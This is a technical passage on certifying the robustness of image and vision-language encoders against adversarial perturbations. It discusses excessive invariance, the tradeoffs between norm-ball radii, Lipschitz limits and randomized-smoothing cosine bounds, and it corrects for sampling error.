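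Ordinary test sets do not reveal any of this, and the paper uses a small invented task to explain why. The true class is the sign of one feature, which is always +0.5 or −0.5. Another feature is always +1 or −1, and its sign almost always matches the class in the cleaned-up training data. A classifier that uses only the larger feature is nearly perfectly accurate and withstands every ℓ∞ change up to 0.99, but a change slightly above 0.5 can reverse the true class. MNIST has a similar shortcut, since the number of bright pixels predicts fairly well whether a digit is an 8. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data made models' labels match people's more often, though models trained against large perturbations still did worse than the ordinarily trained model.

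### How close other meanings lie in natural photographs

A digit consists of a few strokes, so it is easy to change. Photographs contain more detail, but Tramèr and colleagues found similar cases in ImageNet. They replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a perturbation of ℓ2 norm 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry using one of norm 22. Random noise of the same norms was imperceptible.

By comparison, an illusion attack that shifts every value in a 224 × 224 colour photograph by 16/255 makes a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 24.3. An ℓ2 certificate that covers every such attack must therefore also cover the pineapple and the strawberry.

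Small objects make the limit tighter. An object of 20 × 20 pixels takes up less than 1% of the photograph and has 1,200 colour values. If each value differs from the background by 0.3, erasing the object changes the photograph by an ℓ2 distance of $0.3\sqrt{1200}\approx 10.4$. An ℓ2 ball large enough to contain every 8/255 attack has a radius of 12.2, so it also contains the photograph without the object.

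An ℓ∞ certificate avoids this problem. Replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes some pixels by a large amount, so the new image is far outside an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 around the original. For certifying robustness to slight changes in many pixels, an ℓ∞ proof is better than an ℓ2 proof with a radius large enough to cover the same attacks.

But small ℓ∞ changes can also alter meaning, especially in small pictures. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their best classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel photographs, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. From a small human study, they estimated that the original label no longer fit about 10% of the attacked pictures. Their model reached 74% accuracy under attack, and they predicted that with further scaling accuracy would level off near 90%,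 close to human performance. If those estimates are right, a robust accuracy well above 90% on these pictures would be suspicious, because the extra accuracy would come from matching labels that people no longer accept.

For larger photographs, the best evidence comes from Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. People saw each photograph for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine animal categories. Random changes with an ℓ2 norm up to 30 had little effect on their answers. The researchers then used networks to search the same range for changes that would alter the category. Changes designed on an ordinary network barely affected people's answers, but those designed on a robustly trained network, at a norm of 30, made about 90% of answers differ from the original category. When the search targeted a particular category, people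 chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

With only nine options, a merely confusing picture can also produce a different answer, so the 90% may overstate how often the meaning changed. The 60% is harder to explain by confusion. Viewing times of up to 800 milliseconds made little difference. Most photographs seem to have pictures with another meaning within an ℓ2 distance of 30, but adding random noise almost never produces them. A certifier who tests a radius with random noise alone will therefore conclude that the radius is safe. A robustly trained network is much better at finding these pictures, and the handmade digits suggest that a person with an image editor may be better still.

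### The counterexample for embeddings

Zhang and colleagues discuss embedding stability, which requires inputs within a distance δ of each other to have embeddings within a distance γ of each other. If δ is too small, an attacker can use a perturbation larger than δ. If δ is too large, the encoder has to give similar embeddings to images with unrelated meanings.

They support this with altered versions of one photograph. One perturbation, larger than 0.3 in the ℓ∞ norm, leaves the picture looking similar, so δ should be above 0.3. Another, smaller than 0.3, visibly changes the picture, so δ should be below 0.3. They conclude that no ℓ∞ value for δ is right.

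A single counterexample refutes the claim that some ℓ∞ radius separates every change that preserves an image's meaning from every change that alters it. It does not show how many photographs have this problem, rule out other distances, or show that small radii contain changed meanings. The counterexample's change of 0.3 is 76 brightness steps, more than twice the largest budget (32/255) in the same paper's tests of image illusions. Since attacks of one brightness step succeeded on most photographs, a certificate at a few steps would block the least visible attacks while staying far below the size of the counterexample. Larger perturbations, including some that people overlook, would remain possible.

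Zhang and colleagues also wrote that the certified robustness then available for classifiers could not be applied to encoders without fixing a task. Xia and colleagues have since certified embeddings directly, but they still use an ℓ2 ball to define the permitted inputs. Certification still lacks a distance between inputs that matches meaning for every task, and Zhang and colleagues knew of none. They argue that learned measures of perceptual similarity do not provide one because those measures only group images according to the labels of a particular classifier.

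This should not be surprising, given the logic of Lemma 4. An encoder is supposed to place inputs with related meanings close together. An input distance that already did this for every task would serve the encoder's main purpose.

### What a label certificate forces and an embedding certificate allows

The counterexample is about images, so it holds whatever the model returns, but its consequences depend on the output. A label certificate guarantees the same label for every image in the ball, so if one image has a different meaning, the model must make an error. An embedding certificate only guarantees that the embedding moves no farther than some tolerance m.

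Suppose a picture with another meaning lies inside the certified ball, and an application needs its embedding to be at least s away from the original's. If m is smaller than s, the encoder cannot separate the two embeddings by that much, so it is excessively invariant. If m is at least s, the bound allows the required separation, but the certificate then doesn't prevent an attacker from moving the embedding as far as a real change of meaning would. The proof might still exclude some targets in other directions, but not every embedding at that distance.

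Like the tolerance, the value of s depends on the task. A search engine for bird-watchers needs a larger s than a system that only separates photographs from scanned invoices. Zhang and colleagues similarly point out that, with encoders trained on perturbed images, fine-grained classification may need to tell apart embeddings that differ by less than γ, the distance the defence allows an embedding to move. A supplier who certifies one encoder for every customer therefore has to plan for the customer with the most demanding task.

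### The limits on the Lipschitz constant

The conflict can also arise when the other picture lies outside the ball, because an encoder with a limited rate of change needs some distance to move from one embedding to another. The Lipschitz constant L is an upper limit on that rate:

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\|\le L\,\|x-x'\|\quad\text{for all inputs } x,x'$$

Let d be the distance between two inputs of different meaning and s the separation that their embeddings need. Then s can be at most Ld, so L has to be at least s/d. Now let ε be the attack budget and m the largest movement that the system tolerates. A perturbation can move the embedding by as much as Lε as far as the constant can show, so proving the tolerance this way requires L to be at most m/ε. Together,

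$$\frac{s}{d}\le L\le\frac{m}{\varepsilon}$$

Usefulness sets the lower limit on L, and security sets the upper limit. Some value of L satisfies both only if $\varepsilon\le d\,m/s$. Calculating L for a real network is a separate problem, but if the inequality fails, we know beforehand that no suitable network exists.

For the goldfinch and the pineapple, d = 19. If the application requires a cosine similarity of at most 0.6 between their unit-length embeddings, then s = 0.894 and the lower limit on L is 0.894/19 = 0.047. If an attacked photograph must also keep a similarity of at least 0.95 to the original, then m = 0.316. The table gives the upper limit on L when an ℓ2 certificate has to cover various ℓ∞ budgets on a 224 × 224 colour photograph.

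| ℓ∞ budget | ℓ2 radius needed | Upper limit on L | Compatible with L ≥ 0.047? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 1.52 | 0.208 | yes |
| 4/255 | 6.09 | 0.052 | barely |
| 8/255 | 12.2 | 0.026 | no |
| 16/255 | 24.3 | 0.013 | no |

A different kind of certificate would not help with the last two rows. An equal blend of the two photographs is at distance 9.5 from each. If both photographs have a certified radius of at least 9.5, the blend's embedding must lie within m of the goldfinch's and within m of the pineapple's, so those two embeddings are at most 2m = 0.632 apart. The application requires 0.894. This follows from the triangle inequality alone, so it applies to any method of certifying an encoder, including averaging over random noise.

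At smaller radii, the Lipschitz inequality is stricter than necessary because L is the encoder's maximum rate of change over the whole input space. An encoder that changes quickly between two photographs may be nearly constant around each of them, and a certificate computed separately for each input can use that lower local rate.

Loosening the tolerance permits a larger radius, but the guarantee can become too weak to keep the two photographs' embeddings apart. With the threshold of 0.5 that Xia and colleagues chose, m is 1 and the inequality permits ε up to 21.2. But 1 is more than s, so the goldfinch's embedding could move all the way to the pineapple's. To keep an attacked photograph closer to its own original embedding than to the other one, m has to be below s/2. Putting that into the inequality gives ε < d/2, whatever the value of s, so if both photographs need this protection, the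 certified radius must stay below half the distance between them.

A certifier can use this by collecting close pairs of images from the application that need different embeddings. The pair with the largest s/d sets the minimum for L. Since someone may find a closer pair later, the largest permitted radius calculated from the collection may be too high but not too low.

### Sensitive in one direction and stable in another

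Both limits treat every direction alike because they use a ball, but real encoders are more sensitive to some directions than to others. The earlier classifier, which compares the two columns of a four-pixel picture, has a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.3. Brightening all four pixels by 0.2 is a larger change, with a norm of 0.4, yet it leaves the score unchanged. The classifier is sensitive to the direction that matters for its task and unaffected by uniform brightening, but the radius reflects only the more sensitive direction.

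The same thing can happen with an encoder. Suppose its embedding moves by 0.5 per unit along a direction that replaces the object in the picture, and by 0.01 per unit along a direction that adds faint noise. If those rates stay constant, the embedding reaches a tolerance of 0.316 after a change of 0.63 in the object direction or 31.6 in the noise direction. The certified radius is therefore 0.63, which looks poor even though the encoder behaves as we would want.

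Swapping the two rates gives an encoder whose embedding barely moves when the object changes but moves a long way under faint noise. This encoder is useless and easy to attack, yet its certified radius is still 0.63. No single radius can distinguish the two encoders, because it measures the distance to the first excessive movement of the embedding, not whether the picture's meaning changed along the way.

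Experiments have found such differences in trained networks. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) examined 12 output units of a robustly trained ResNet50, each of which responds to one image category, using 10 natural photographs per unit. For each photograph, the method generated one picture with very different pixels that kept the unit equally active, and another that stayed close to the photograph but silenced the unit. The same unit was therefore stable over long distances in some directions and sensitive over short ones in others. Gaziv and colleagues found the same property in people, on whom random and guided changes of equal norm had very different effects.

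This weakens the idea of an unavoidable tradeoff. An encoder can be both robust to noise and responsive to meaning if noise and changes in meaning lie in different directions. However, the certified region can then no longer be a simple ball. A certifier could instead use a stretched region that extends far in harmless directions and stops early in meaningful ones, but identifying those directions at every image again requires much of the knowledge that Lemma 4 equates with a perfect classifier.

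### Evidence that robust training can reduce excessive invariance

Ordinary networks, which are not trained for robustness, are also excessively invariant, so robustness cannot be the only cause. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built a classifier that keeps all the information in an image and can run backwards. Some of its final values determine the class scores, and the rest have no effect on them. They combined the class scores from one image with the remaining values from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet classes as the first. The classifier was about as accurate as VGG19, a standard network, with an error of 29.5% compared with 28.7%. An attack on an ordinary ResNet152 revealed the same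 failure.

Jacobsen and colleagues trace this to the usual training loss, which encourages a network to find enough features to predict the label, but not to use the rest. Their definition doesn't limit the size of the change, so their images may be very far from the originals. Tramèr and colleagues therefore added the bound ε. Without it, any digit that a classifier misclassifies would count as an invariance-based example.

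Some invariance is unavoidable because a continuous encoder with fewer output than input dimensions must give some different images the same embedding. This is a problem when those images differ in meaning.

Robust training seems to make images with unrelated content less likely to have nearly the same embedding. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) studied the layer just before a classifier's output, which serves as an embedding of the image. They changed one photograph until its embedding was close to that of a second, target photograph. With an ordinary network, the changed photograph often still looked like its original, so two pictures with unrelated content had almost the same embedding. With a robustly trained network, getting close to the target's embedding required a change much larger than the perturbations used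 in training, and the changed photograph then resembled the target.

This is the opposite of what one might expect from the digit experiments. Tramèr and colleagues describe the result as orthogonal to theirs, because they study final labels and bounded changes, and they write that their argument "implies nothing about the model's feature layers". An encoder's output is much closer to a feature layer than to a label, so their theorem does not establish the tradeoff for embeddings on its own. The argument from s, m, d and ε establishes it only where those values conflict.

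The evidence from Engstrom and colleagues is also limited, because their networks classified images, mostly into nine broad categories, and had no text encoder. Failing to find two different pictures with the same embedding also does not prove that none exist. However, the robust CLIP models that Yang and Zhou attacked behaved similarly, with lower similarities to the target and more recognisable traces of it.

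Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured excessive invariance in CLIP from another angle. They started with random noise and adjusted it until its similarity to a text such as "a photo of a bedroom" exceeded 0.6, about twice what natural photographs reach. All the resulting pictures still looked like noise. To estimate how many independent ways such pictures can vary, they used the participation ratio,

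$$\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

where the λ are the variances of the pictures along their main directions of variation. The ratio equals n if the variation is spread evenly over n directions. It was above 135,000 for CLIP's pictures, out of a possible 150,528, and about 20 for real photographs. A string of random letters in place of the text gave much the same result.

Salvatore and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to this set, which extends in so many directions that it passes close to almost every image. On this account, sensitivity and excessive invariance have a common cause. Across 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers, those with higher accuracy under attack had smaller sets. The ratio fell from about 3,060 in an ordinary network to about 250 in the most robust ones, compared with about 10 for natural images. The networks also differ in other ways, so the correlation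 does not prove that shrinking the set makes a network robust.

The results are compatible because they concern different pictures. Tramèr and colleagues count only pictures that are close to a natural image and that people can assign to another class. They explicitly exclude unrecognisable pictures, which make up most of what Salvatore and colleagues found. Robust training can shrink the huge set of noise pictures that a network classifies as bedrooms and also make the network ignore the few brushstrokes that turn a 3 into a 5. The brushstrokes matter more for choosing a radius, because a certified ball around a natural image contains the pictures they produce. The noise pictures matter for a search engine that accepts uploads from anyone.

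### Perturbation sets defined by meaning

Instead of a ball, a certificate can cover a set of transformations that preserve meaning, such as all rotations of a digit by up to 20 degrees. Rotation changes many pixels by large amounts, so this set extends far beyond any small ℓ∞ ball, but it excludes a nearby image with a stroke painted over. For text, Zhang and colleagues mention replacing words with synonyms. They consider images and sounds harder because similarity of meaning is less well defined for them.

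Yang, Montague and Liu (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, extend the idea to variations in shape, size and style. Nobody can write a formula for such a change in pixels, so they describe it with text prompts and use the model's link between text and images to construct the transformation. A number called the extent controls the transformation's strength. Because the boundary between two predicted classes has an exact formula, they can calculate the interval of extents over which the prediction stays the same. They describe the method as the first to certify such variations without collecting extra data for each one.

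A simplified example shows how a formula can yield an interval. Suppose an image embedding e has similarity 0.30 to "cup" and 0.26 to "bowl", and a vector v, derived from prompts, represents "wider". Widening the object by extent t changes the embedding to e + tv. If v is more similar to "bowl" than to "cup" by 0.10, the lead of "cup" is 0.04 − 0.10t, so the prediction stays "cup" for every t from 0 up to 0.4. Rescaling the new vector to length 1 would scale both similarities by the same factor, so the prediction would not change.

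Here, balancing too little robustness against too much invariance means choosing how far a transformation may go. A 6 is still a 6 after a rotation of 20 degrees, but after 180 degrees it is a 9. A cup that gets wider eventually becomes a bowl, and a prediction that stays "cup" beyond that point is wrong even if the proof of its robustness is sound. People can judge the extent of such a change much more easily than an ℓ2 norm. For example, they can look at a series of increasingly wide cups and point to the first one they would no longer call a cup.

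The text-based transformation also introduces a new weakness, because the model's direction for "wider" may not match what happens when real cups get wider. The certified interval would then be correct for that transformation but wrong for photographs. Because the model under test also helps define the test, an error in how it relates text to images can affect both. Yang and colleagues ran experiments on synthetic and real data, but results on chosen examples cannot guarantee that the direction is right for every image.

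A certificate over semantic transformations, such as a wider cup or a different style, protects against variation in ordinary photographs. An adversarial illusion can change pixels in any way that moves the embedding toward the target, so the system still needs a guarantee for a norm ball. The ball's radius must be small enough that people see the same meaning in every image inside it.

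## Bounding the embedding by averaging over random noise

Ordinary training does not guarantee a limit on how far an encoder's embedding can move when the input varies within a norm ball. Randomized smoothing provides one by embedding many copies of the picture with random noise added, instead of the picture itself, and combining the results. The proof does not depend on the details of the network's layers, so it works for encoders too large to analyse layer by layer.

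### Smoothing a classifier

In the version that Cohen and colleagues developed for classifiers, the system adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, classifies the noisy copy, repeats this many times and returns the most frequent label. Let p be the probability of that label at the clean image x. An attacker who moves the image by an ℓ2 distance of at most ε can lower this probability, but not below

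$$p_\varepsilon=\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

Φ(a) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a, so Φ(1.2) = 0.885, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation.

The formula comes from finding the classifier whose label would lose the most probability when x is replaced by the attacked image x′. The noisy copies of x and x′ form two clouds of the same shape, a distance ε apart. The loss is greatest if the label occupies exactly the region where the cloud around x is densest relative to the cloud around x′, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the line from x to x′. Along this line the noise is a one-dimensional normal distribution, however many pixels the image has. For the label to hold a share p of the cloud around x, the boundary has to be Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from x, which puts it Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ standard deviations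 from x′.

The label keeps its majority while $p_\varepsilon$ is above one half, so the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p). The four-pixel picture can be used to check this formula. Its score is 0.6, and noise with σ = 0.25 shifts the score by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. So 88.5% of noisy copies get the label "left brighter", and the radius is 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.3, the same as the direct calculation gave. A real network's boundary is curved, and its smoothed version may withstand larger changes than the formula guarantees.

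A smoothed encoder has to combine the vectors from noisy copies of an input by some method other than a vote, because no two copies get exactly the same vector.

### The average embedding and its Lipschitz constant

The simplest way is to average them. For an encoder f whose outputs have length 1, let $\hat f(x)$ be the expected value of f(x + η), where η is the noise. Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, proved that

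$$\|\hat f(x)-\hat f(x')\|_2\le L\,\|x-x'\|_2,\qquad L=\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi\sigma^2}}\approx\frac{0.80}{\sigma}$$

The constant L bounds how fast the average embedding can change as the image moves. Suppose the attacker moves the image along a unit vector u, and we measure the change in the average embedding along a unit vector v. For Gaussian noise η, the rate of change is the expected value of (v·f(x + η))(u·η), divided by σ². The embedding has length 1, so v·f(x + η) lies between −1 and 1, and the rate is at most the expected absolute value of u·η, divided by σ². Since u·η is a one-dimensional normal variable, its expected absolute value is σ√(2/π). Dividing by σ² gives L = √(2/π)/σ.

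Pautov and colleagues point out that a more obvious generalization from classifiers uses the length of the whole noise vector. That length grows with the number of dimensions, so for a 224 × 224 colour image the constant would be about 388/σ, too large to be useful.

With σ = 0.25, a perturbation of size 0.1 moves the average embedding by at most 0.32. This bound holds for every encoder with outputs of length 1, including an untrained one, so a small L does not show that an encoder is good. If the noise scatters the embeddings in all directions, their average is close to the zero vector, so it hardly moves under attack but also carries very little information about the picture.

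Pautov and colleagues used the bound for few-shot classification, where a system sees only one or a few labelled examples of each class. The average embedding of those examples is the class's prototype, and a new picture gets the class of the nearest one. If $c_1$ is the nearest prototype and $c_2$ another, the distance from the smoothed embedding to the boundary between them is

$$\gamma=\frac{\|c_2-\hat f(x)\|^2-\|c_1-\hat f(x)\|^2}{2\,\|c_2-c_1\|}$$

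and the certified radius is γ/L. The paper prints this formula with ‖c₂ − c₁‖² in the denominator, which looks like a mistake. An embedding that sits exactly on $c_1$ is half of ‖c₂ − c₁‖ away from the boundary, whereas the printed formula gives 1/2 whatever the spacing. For prototypes less than 1 apart it overstates the radius. The paper also considers only the two nearest prototypes, although a third can have a closer boundary if it lies in a different direction, so a certifier should take the smallest γ over all of them.

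### The centre of the smallest ball

*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) replaces the average with the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs. The method works for any output that has a distance measure, including bounding boxes, generated images and embeddings.

Let $\bar f(x)$ be this centre. Suppose the ball of radius R around it contains more than half of the noisy outputs for x and for every x′ within the budget. For any such x′, let $\bar f(x')$ be the centre of the smallest ball that contains half of the noisy outputs for x′. This ball has radius at most R, because the ball around $\bar f(x)$ already contains more than half of those outputs. The two balls must share a point, because one contains half of the same outputs and the other contains more than half. By the triangle inequality, their centres are at most 2R apart.

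To find R, the certifier uses the classifier formula in reverse, treating "inside the ball" as a label. For the ball to keep 55% of the outputs after a perturbation as large as σ, it has to contain Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.55) + 1) = 87% of them at the clean image. For a perturbation of 2σ the share is 98%. (The extra 5 percentage points above one half are a margin for sampling error.)

Finding the smallest ball can be very hard, so in practice the method returns the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others. The ball around that point may be up to twice as large as the smallest one, which loosens the guarantee from 2R to 3R. Suppose 87% of an image's noisy embeddings lie within 0.2 of the returned one, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of at least 0.98. A perturbation of size σ can then move the returned embedding by up to 0.6, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.82.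 Distances between unit vectors never exceed 2, so the 3R bound excludes nothing once R reaches two thirds.

Cosine distance satisfies only a weaker version of the triangle inequality, with an extra factor of 2, so using it directly would replace the factor of 3 with 10. Certifying straight-line distance and converting to cosine distance at the end is slightly better, because the conversion squares the factor of 3, giving 9.

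Kumar and Goldstein argue that an average is more sensitive to outliers than the centre of a ball. This matters little for embeddings of length 1, because replacing one of n noisy copies can shift the average by at most 2/n. Their experiments did not include embedding models. They came closest to a practical result with a face detector, typically guaranteeing that the box around a face would overlap its original position by at least 80% for perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 0.5.

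Neither bound on the output uses a list of labels. The claim by Zhang and colleagues that certification needs a fixed task was therefore already too strong in 2023, since it is correct only for certificates that guarantee a label won't change.

### Deriving the cosine bound

Feature-Space Smoothing, the method of Xia and colleagues, also averages embeddings, but its bound takes into account how the encoder behaves around the particular image. It uses a quantity S that they call the Gaussian robustness score:

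$$S=\frac12\Big(1+\mathbb E\big[\cos(f(x+\eta),\,f(x))\big]\Big)$$

S is the average similarity between the noisy embeddings and the clean one, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the average similarity is 0.92, S is 0.96.

The derivation starts by fixing the clean embedding f(x) and giving every possible input t a score

$$h(t)=\tfrac12\big(1+\cos(f(t),f(x))\big)$$

The average of h over noisy copies of x is S. The formula for smoothed classifiers was about a probability, the average of a function that is 1 where the label occurs and 0 elsewhere. It remains true for any function with values between 0 and 1, because the most damaging function of this kind is still the one that is 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other. So for every x′ within ε of x,

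$$\mathbb E\big[h(x'+\eta)\big]\;\ge\;\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(S)-\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

Since all embeddings have length 1, the cosine in h is simply a dot product, and the average of dot products with a fixed vector is the dot product with the average. The left side is therefore $\tfrac12(1+\hat f(x')\cdot f(x))$. Multiplying by 2 and subtracting 1 gives

$$\hat f(x')\cdot f(x)\;\ge\;2\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(S)-\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)-1$$

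The last step turns the dot product into a cosine by dividing by the length of $\hat f(x')$. An average of unit vectors has length at most 1, so the division can only increase a positive number, and

$$\cos\big(\hat f(x'),f(x)\big)\;\ge\;2\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(S)-\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)-1$$

This step fails if the right side is negative, because dividing a negative number by a length below 1 makes it more negative. The theorem doesn't state that the right side must be nonnegative, but this doesn't matter in practice because nobody would want to certify a negative similarity.

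If S = 0.96, σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(0.96) = 1.751, and subtracting 0.1/0.25 = 0.4 leaves 1.351. Since Φ(1.351) is 0.912, the bound is 2 × 0.912 − 1 = 0.82. No perturbation of ℓ2 norm 0.1 or less can turn the smoothed embedding more than 35 degrees away from the clean one.

To get a radius for a lowest acceptable similarity c, one solves the same inequality for ε:

$$R=\sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(S)-\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1+c}{2}\right)\right)$$

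With Xia and colleagues' threshold of c = 0.5, the example has a radius of 0.25 × (1.751 − 0.674) = 0.27.

The Lipschitz bound of Pautov and colleagues gives a weaker result for the same numbers. The smoothed embedding of the clean image has a dot product of 0.92 with f(x), and moving the embedding by 0.32 could reduce that to 0.60. The cosine bound falls as fast as L allows only where S is 0.5, and at S = 0.96 it starts to fall at less than a quarter of that rate.

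However, the two bounds compare different pairs of vectors. The cosine bound compares the smoothed embedding of the attacked image with the ordinary embedding of the clean one. Even with ε = 0, it guarantees a cosine of only 0.92, because smoothing alone shifts the embedding. This bound suits a search engine that stores ordinary embeddings of its pictures and smooths only the uploads. If the system smooths both, it compares $\hat f(x')$ with $\hat f(x)$. The cosine bound places these within 35 and 23 degrees of f(x), respectively, so they could be as much as 58 degrees apart. The Lipschitz bound limits the angle to about 20 degrees, given that $\hat f(x)$ has a length of at least 0.92. The choice of formula should therefore depend on which embeddings the application compares.

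### More noise, and how to repair its damage

The bound depends on the perturbation budget ε only through the ratio ε/σ, so doubling the noise level σ has the same effect as halving ε. This is because stronger noise hides more of the attacker's change. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, noise with σ = 0.25 typically shifts each value by dozens of brightness steps. Its ℓ2 norm on a 224 × 224 colour image is about 97, compared with 0.1 for the perturbation in the example.

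The noise also obscures the image, so as σ grows, the noisy embeddings move away from the clean one and S falls. In the example, increasing σ from 0.25 to 0.5 extends the radius only if the average similarity between noisy and clean embeddings, which was 0.92 at σ = 0.25, stays above 0.77. Whether it does depends on the encoder. Training on clean photographs does little to prepare a network for heavy noise, and retraining a large encoder is expensive, since the language model or text encoder attached to it may need adjusting too.

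Xia and colleagues keep the encoder's weights fixed and add one small network before it and another after it. The first, a denoiser with about 10 million parameters, receives the noisy picture. They train it to restore the pixels and to make the restored picture's embedding similar to the clean picture's. The second, a mapper, receives the embedding and the value of σ and adds a correction. They train it to make the corrected embedding similar to the clean one, and they penalize changes to the mean and spread of the embedding's coordinates so that whatever uses the embeddings still receives similarly distributed values. They also penalize any correction when there is no noise. Neither network needs labelled images.

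The denoiser contributes more than the mapper. For classification with CLIP, the denoiser alone raised the average certified radius from 0.34 to 0.73, while the mapper alone raised it to 0.62. Using both raised it to 0.82.

Adding the two networks does not weaken the proof in principle, because smoothing works for any fixed function and the networks become part of the encoder. But the derivation needs every noisy embedding to have length 1, and adding a correction usually changes the length. Suppose nine of ten noisy embeddings match the clean one exactly, while the tenth points the opposite way and the mapper has made it 20 times as long. The average cosine with the clean embedding is 0.8, yet the average vector points the opposite way. Scaling each corrected embedding back to length 1 before averaging solves the problem. Xia and colleagues assume unit length in their general definition,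 but do not mention this rescaling when they define the encoder with the two networks added, so a reader would need to check the code for it before relying on their certificate.

### Certified radii for three encoders

Xia and colleagues trained the denoiser and mapper on 5,000 images from 50 ImageNet classes, then tested them on 2,500 other images from the same classes, using 10,000 noisy copies of each. The percentages in the table are the shares of images whose cosine similarity bound stays above 0.5 at the given ℓ2 budget.

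| Encoder | σ | Denoiser and mapper | ε = 0.125 | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.25 | no | 41.0% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.118 |
| CLIP | 0.25 | yes | 99.0% | 63.0% | 0% | 0.267 |
| CLIP | 0.5 | no | 35.6% | 2.6% | 0% | 0.101 |
| CLIP | 0.5 | yes | 99.5% | 94.3% | 37.2% | 0.455 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.25 | no | 59.2% | 2.0% | 0% | 0.130 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.25 | yes | 99.7% | 81.6% | 0% | 0.304 |
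| SigLIP 2 | 0.5 | no | 51.8% | 5.6% | 0% | 0.134 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.5 | yes | 99.7% | 98.1% | 56.4% | 0.514 |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.25 | no | 16.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.068 |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.25 | yes | 93.8% | 53.4% | 0% | 0.248 |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.5 | no | 2.6% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.009 |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.5 | yes | 90.9% | 74.0% | 22.0% | 0.363 |

Without the denoiser and mapper, doubling the noise raised the average radius slightly for SigLIP 2, lowered it for CLIP and reduced it to nearly zero for EVA-CLIP. With them, doubling the noise increased the radius by about 70% for CLIP and SigLIP 2 and by less than half for EVA-CLIP. So a large part of the certificate comes from these two networks, which were tested only on new pictures of classes they were trained on. For medical scans or product photographs, the certifier would have to measure S again. The theorem would still hold, but the radii might be smaller.

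In the formula for R with σ = 0.5, a radius of 0.101 corresponds to an average similarity of 0.62 between noisy and clean embeddings, and a radius of 0.455 corresponds to an average similarity of 0.89.

The radius depends heavily on the similarity threshold. An image with CLIP's average radius of 0.455 at a threshold of 0.5 has a radius of only 0.15 if the similarity must stay above 0.8, and none if it must stay above 0.9, because the noise alone lowers the similarity to 0.89. For a task that requires small angles, less noise or a better denoiser may therefore be more useful than a large σ.

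### Sampling error

All the formulas so far use exact averages over infinitely many noisy copies. A certifier can't compute these averages, so it estimates them from a sample. Because the estimate can be too high, certifiers typically use a lower confidence bound, a value that the true average exceeds with a chosen probability such as 99.9%.

Kumar and Goldstein account for sampling error in their procedure. Their certificate holds with 99% probability, and the procedure abstains when the sample does not support one. Pautov and colleagues also account for sampling error, but they first had to remove a bias. The squared distance from an estimated average to a prototype is too large on average, because random error in the estimate adds to it. They remove this bias by computing two averages from independent noise, subtracting the prototype from each, and taking the dot product of the results.

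Xia and colleagues prove the theorem for the exact S in their appendix, but their experiments use a point estimate, the average over 10,000 noisy copies. Neither the proof nor the experiments include a confidence bound, although the ordinary smoothed classifier they use for comparison has one. The radii in the table are therefore estimates of certified radii, and the true radius for any particular image may be smaller than the calculated one.

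The correction is simple because the scores lie between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of bounded random values can stray from its expectation, the true S is at least

$$S_{\text{low}}=\hat S-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2N}}$$

with probability 1 − α, where $\hat S$ is the average over N noisy copies. For N = 10,000 and α = 0.001, the amount to subtract is 0.0186. In the worked example, this lowers S from 0.96 to 0.941 and the bound on cosine similarity from 0.82 to 0.76. With 100,000 copies the bound would be 0.80. An image with CLIP's average radius of 0.455 would keep about 0.38.

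These corrections are pessimistic because Hoeffding's inequality allows for scores that jump between 0 and 1. If the noisy copies of an image all score about the same, an inequality that uses their measured spread would subtract much less. The published radii are therefore probably not far off, but calling them "certified" implies a stronger claim. Adding the missing bound would require no new samples.

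The 99.9% confidence also applies to each image separately, so up to two or three of 2,500 certificates can be expected to be false. To be 99.9% sure that all of them hold, the certifier would have to divide α by 2,500. Because α appears inside a logarithm, this raises the subtracted amount only from 0.0186 to 0.027.

### The procedure and its cost

With the corrections above, certifying an image by Feature-Space Smoothing takes the following steps.

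1. Choose the noise level σ, the lowest acceptable similarity c, the number of noisy copies N and the error probability α.
2. Train the denoiser and the mapper for the chosen encoder, then freeze all weights. Xia and colleagues used 8 noisy copies of each training image.
3. Embed the clean image once without noise and scale the result to length 1.
4. Make N noisy copies. Pass each through the denoiser, the encoder and the mapper, scale the result to length 1, and record its cosine similarity to the clean embedding.
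5. Average the N similarities, convert the average to $\hat S$, and subtract the sampling correction to get $S_{\text{low}}$.
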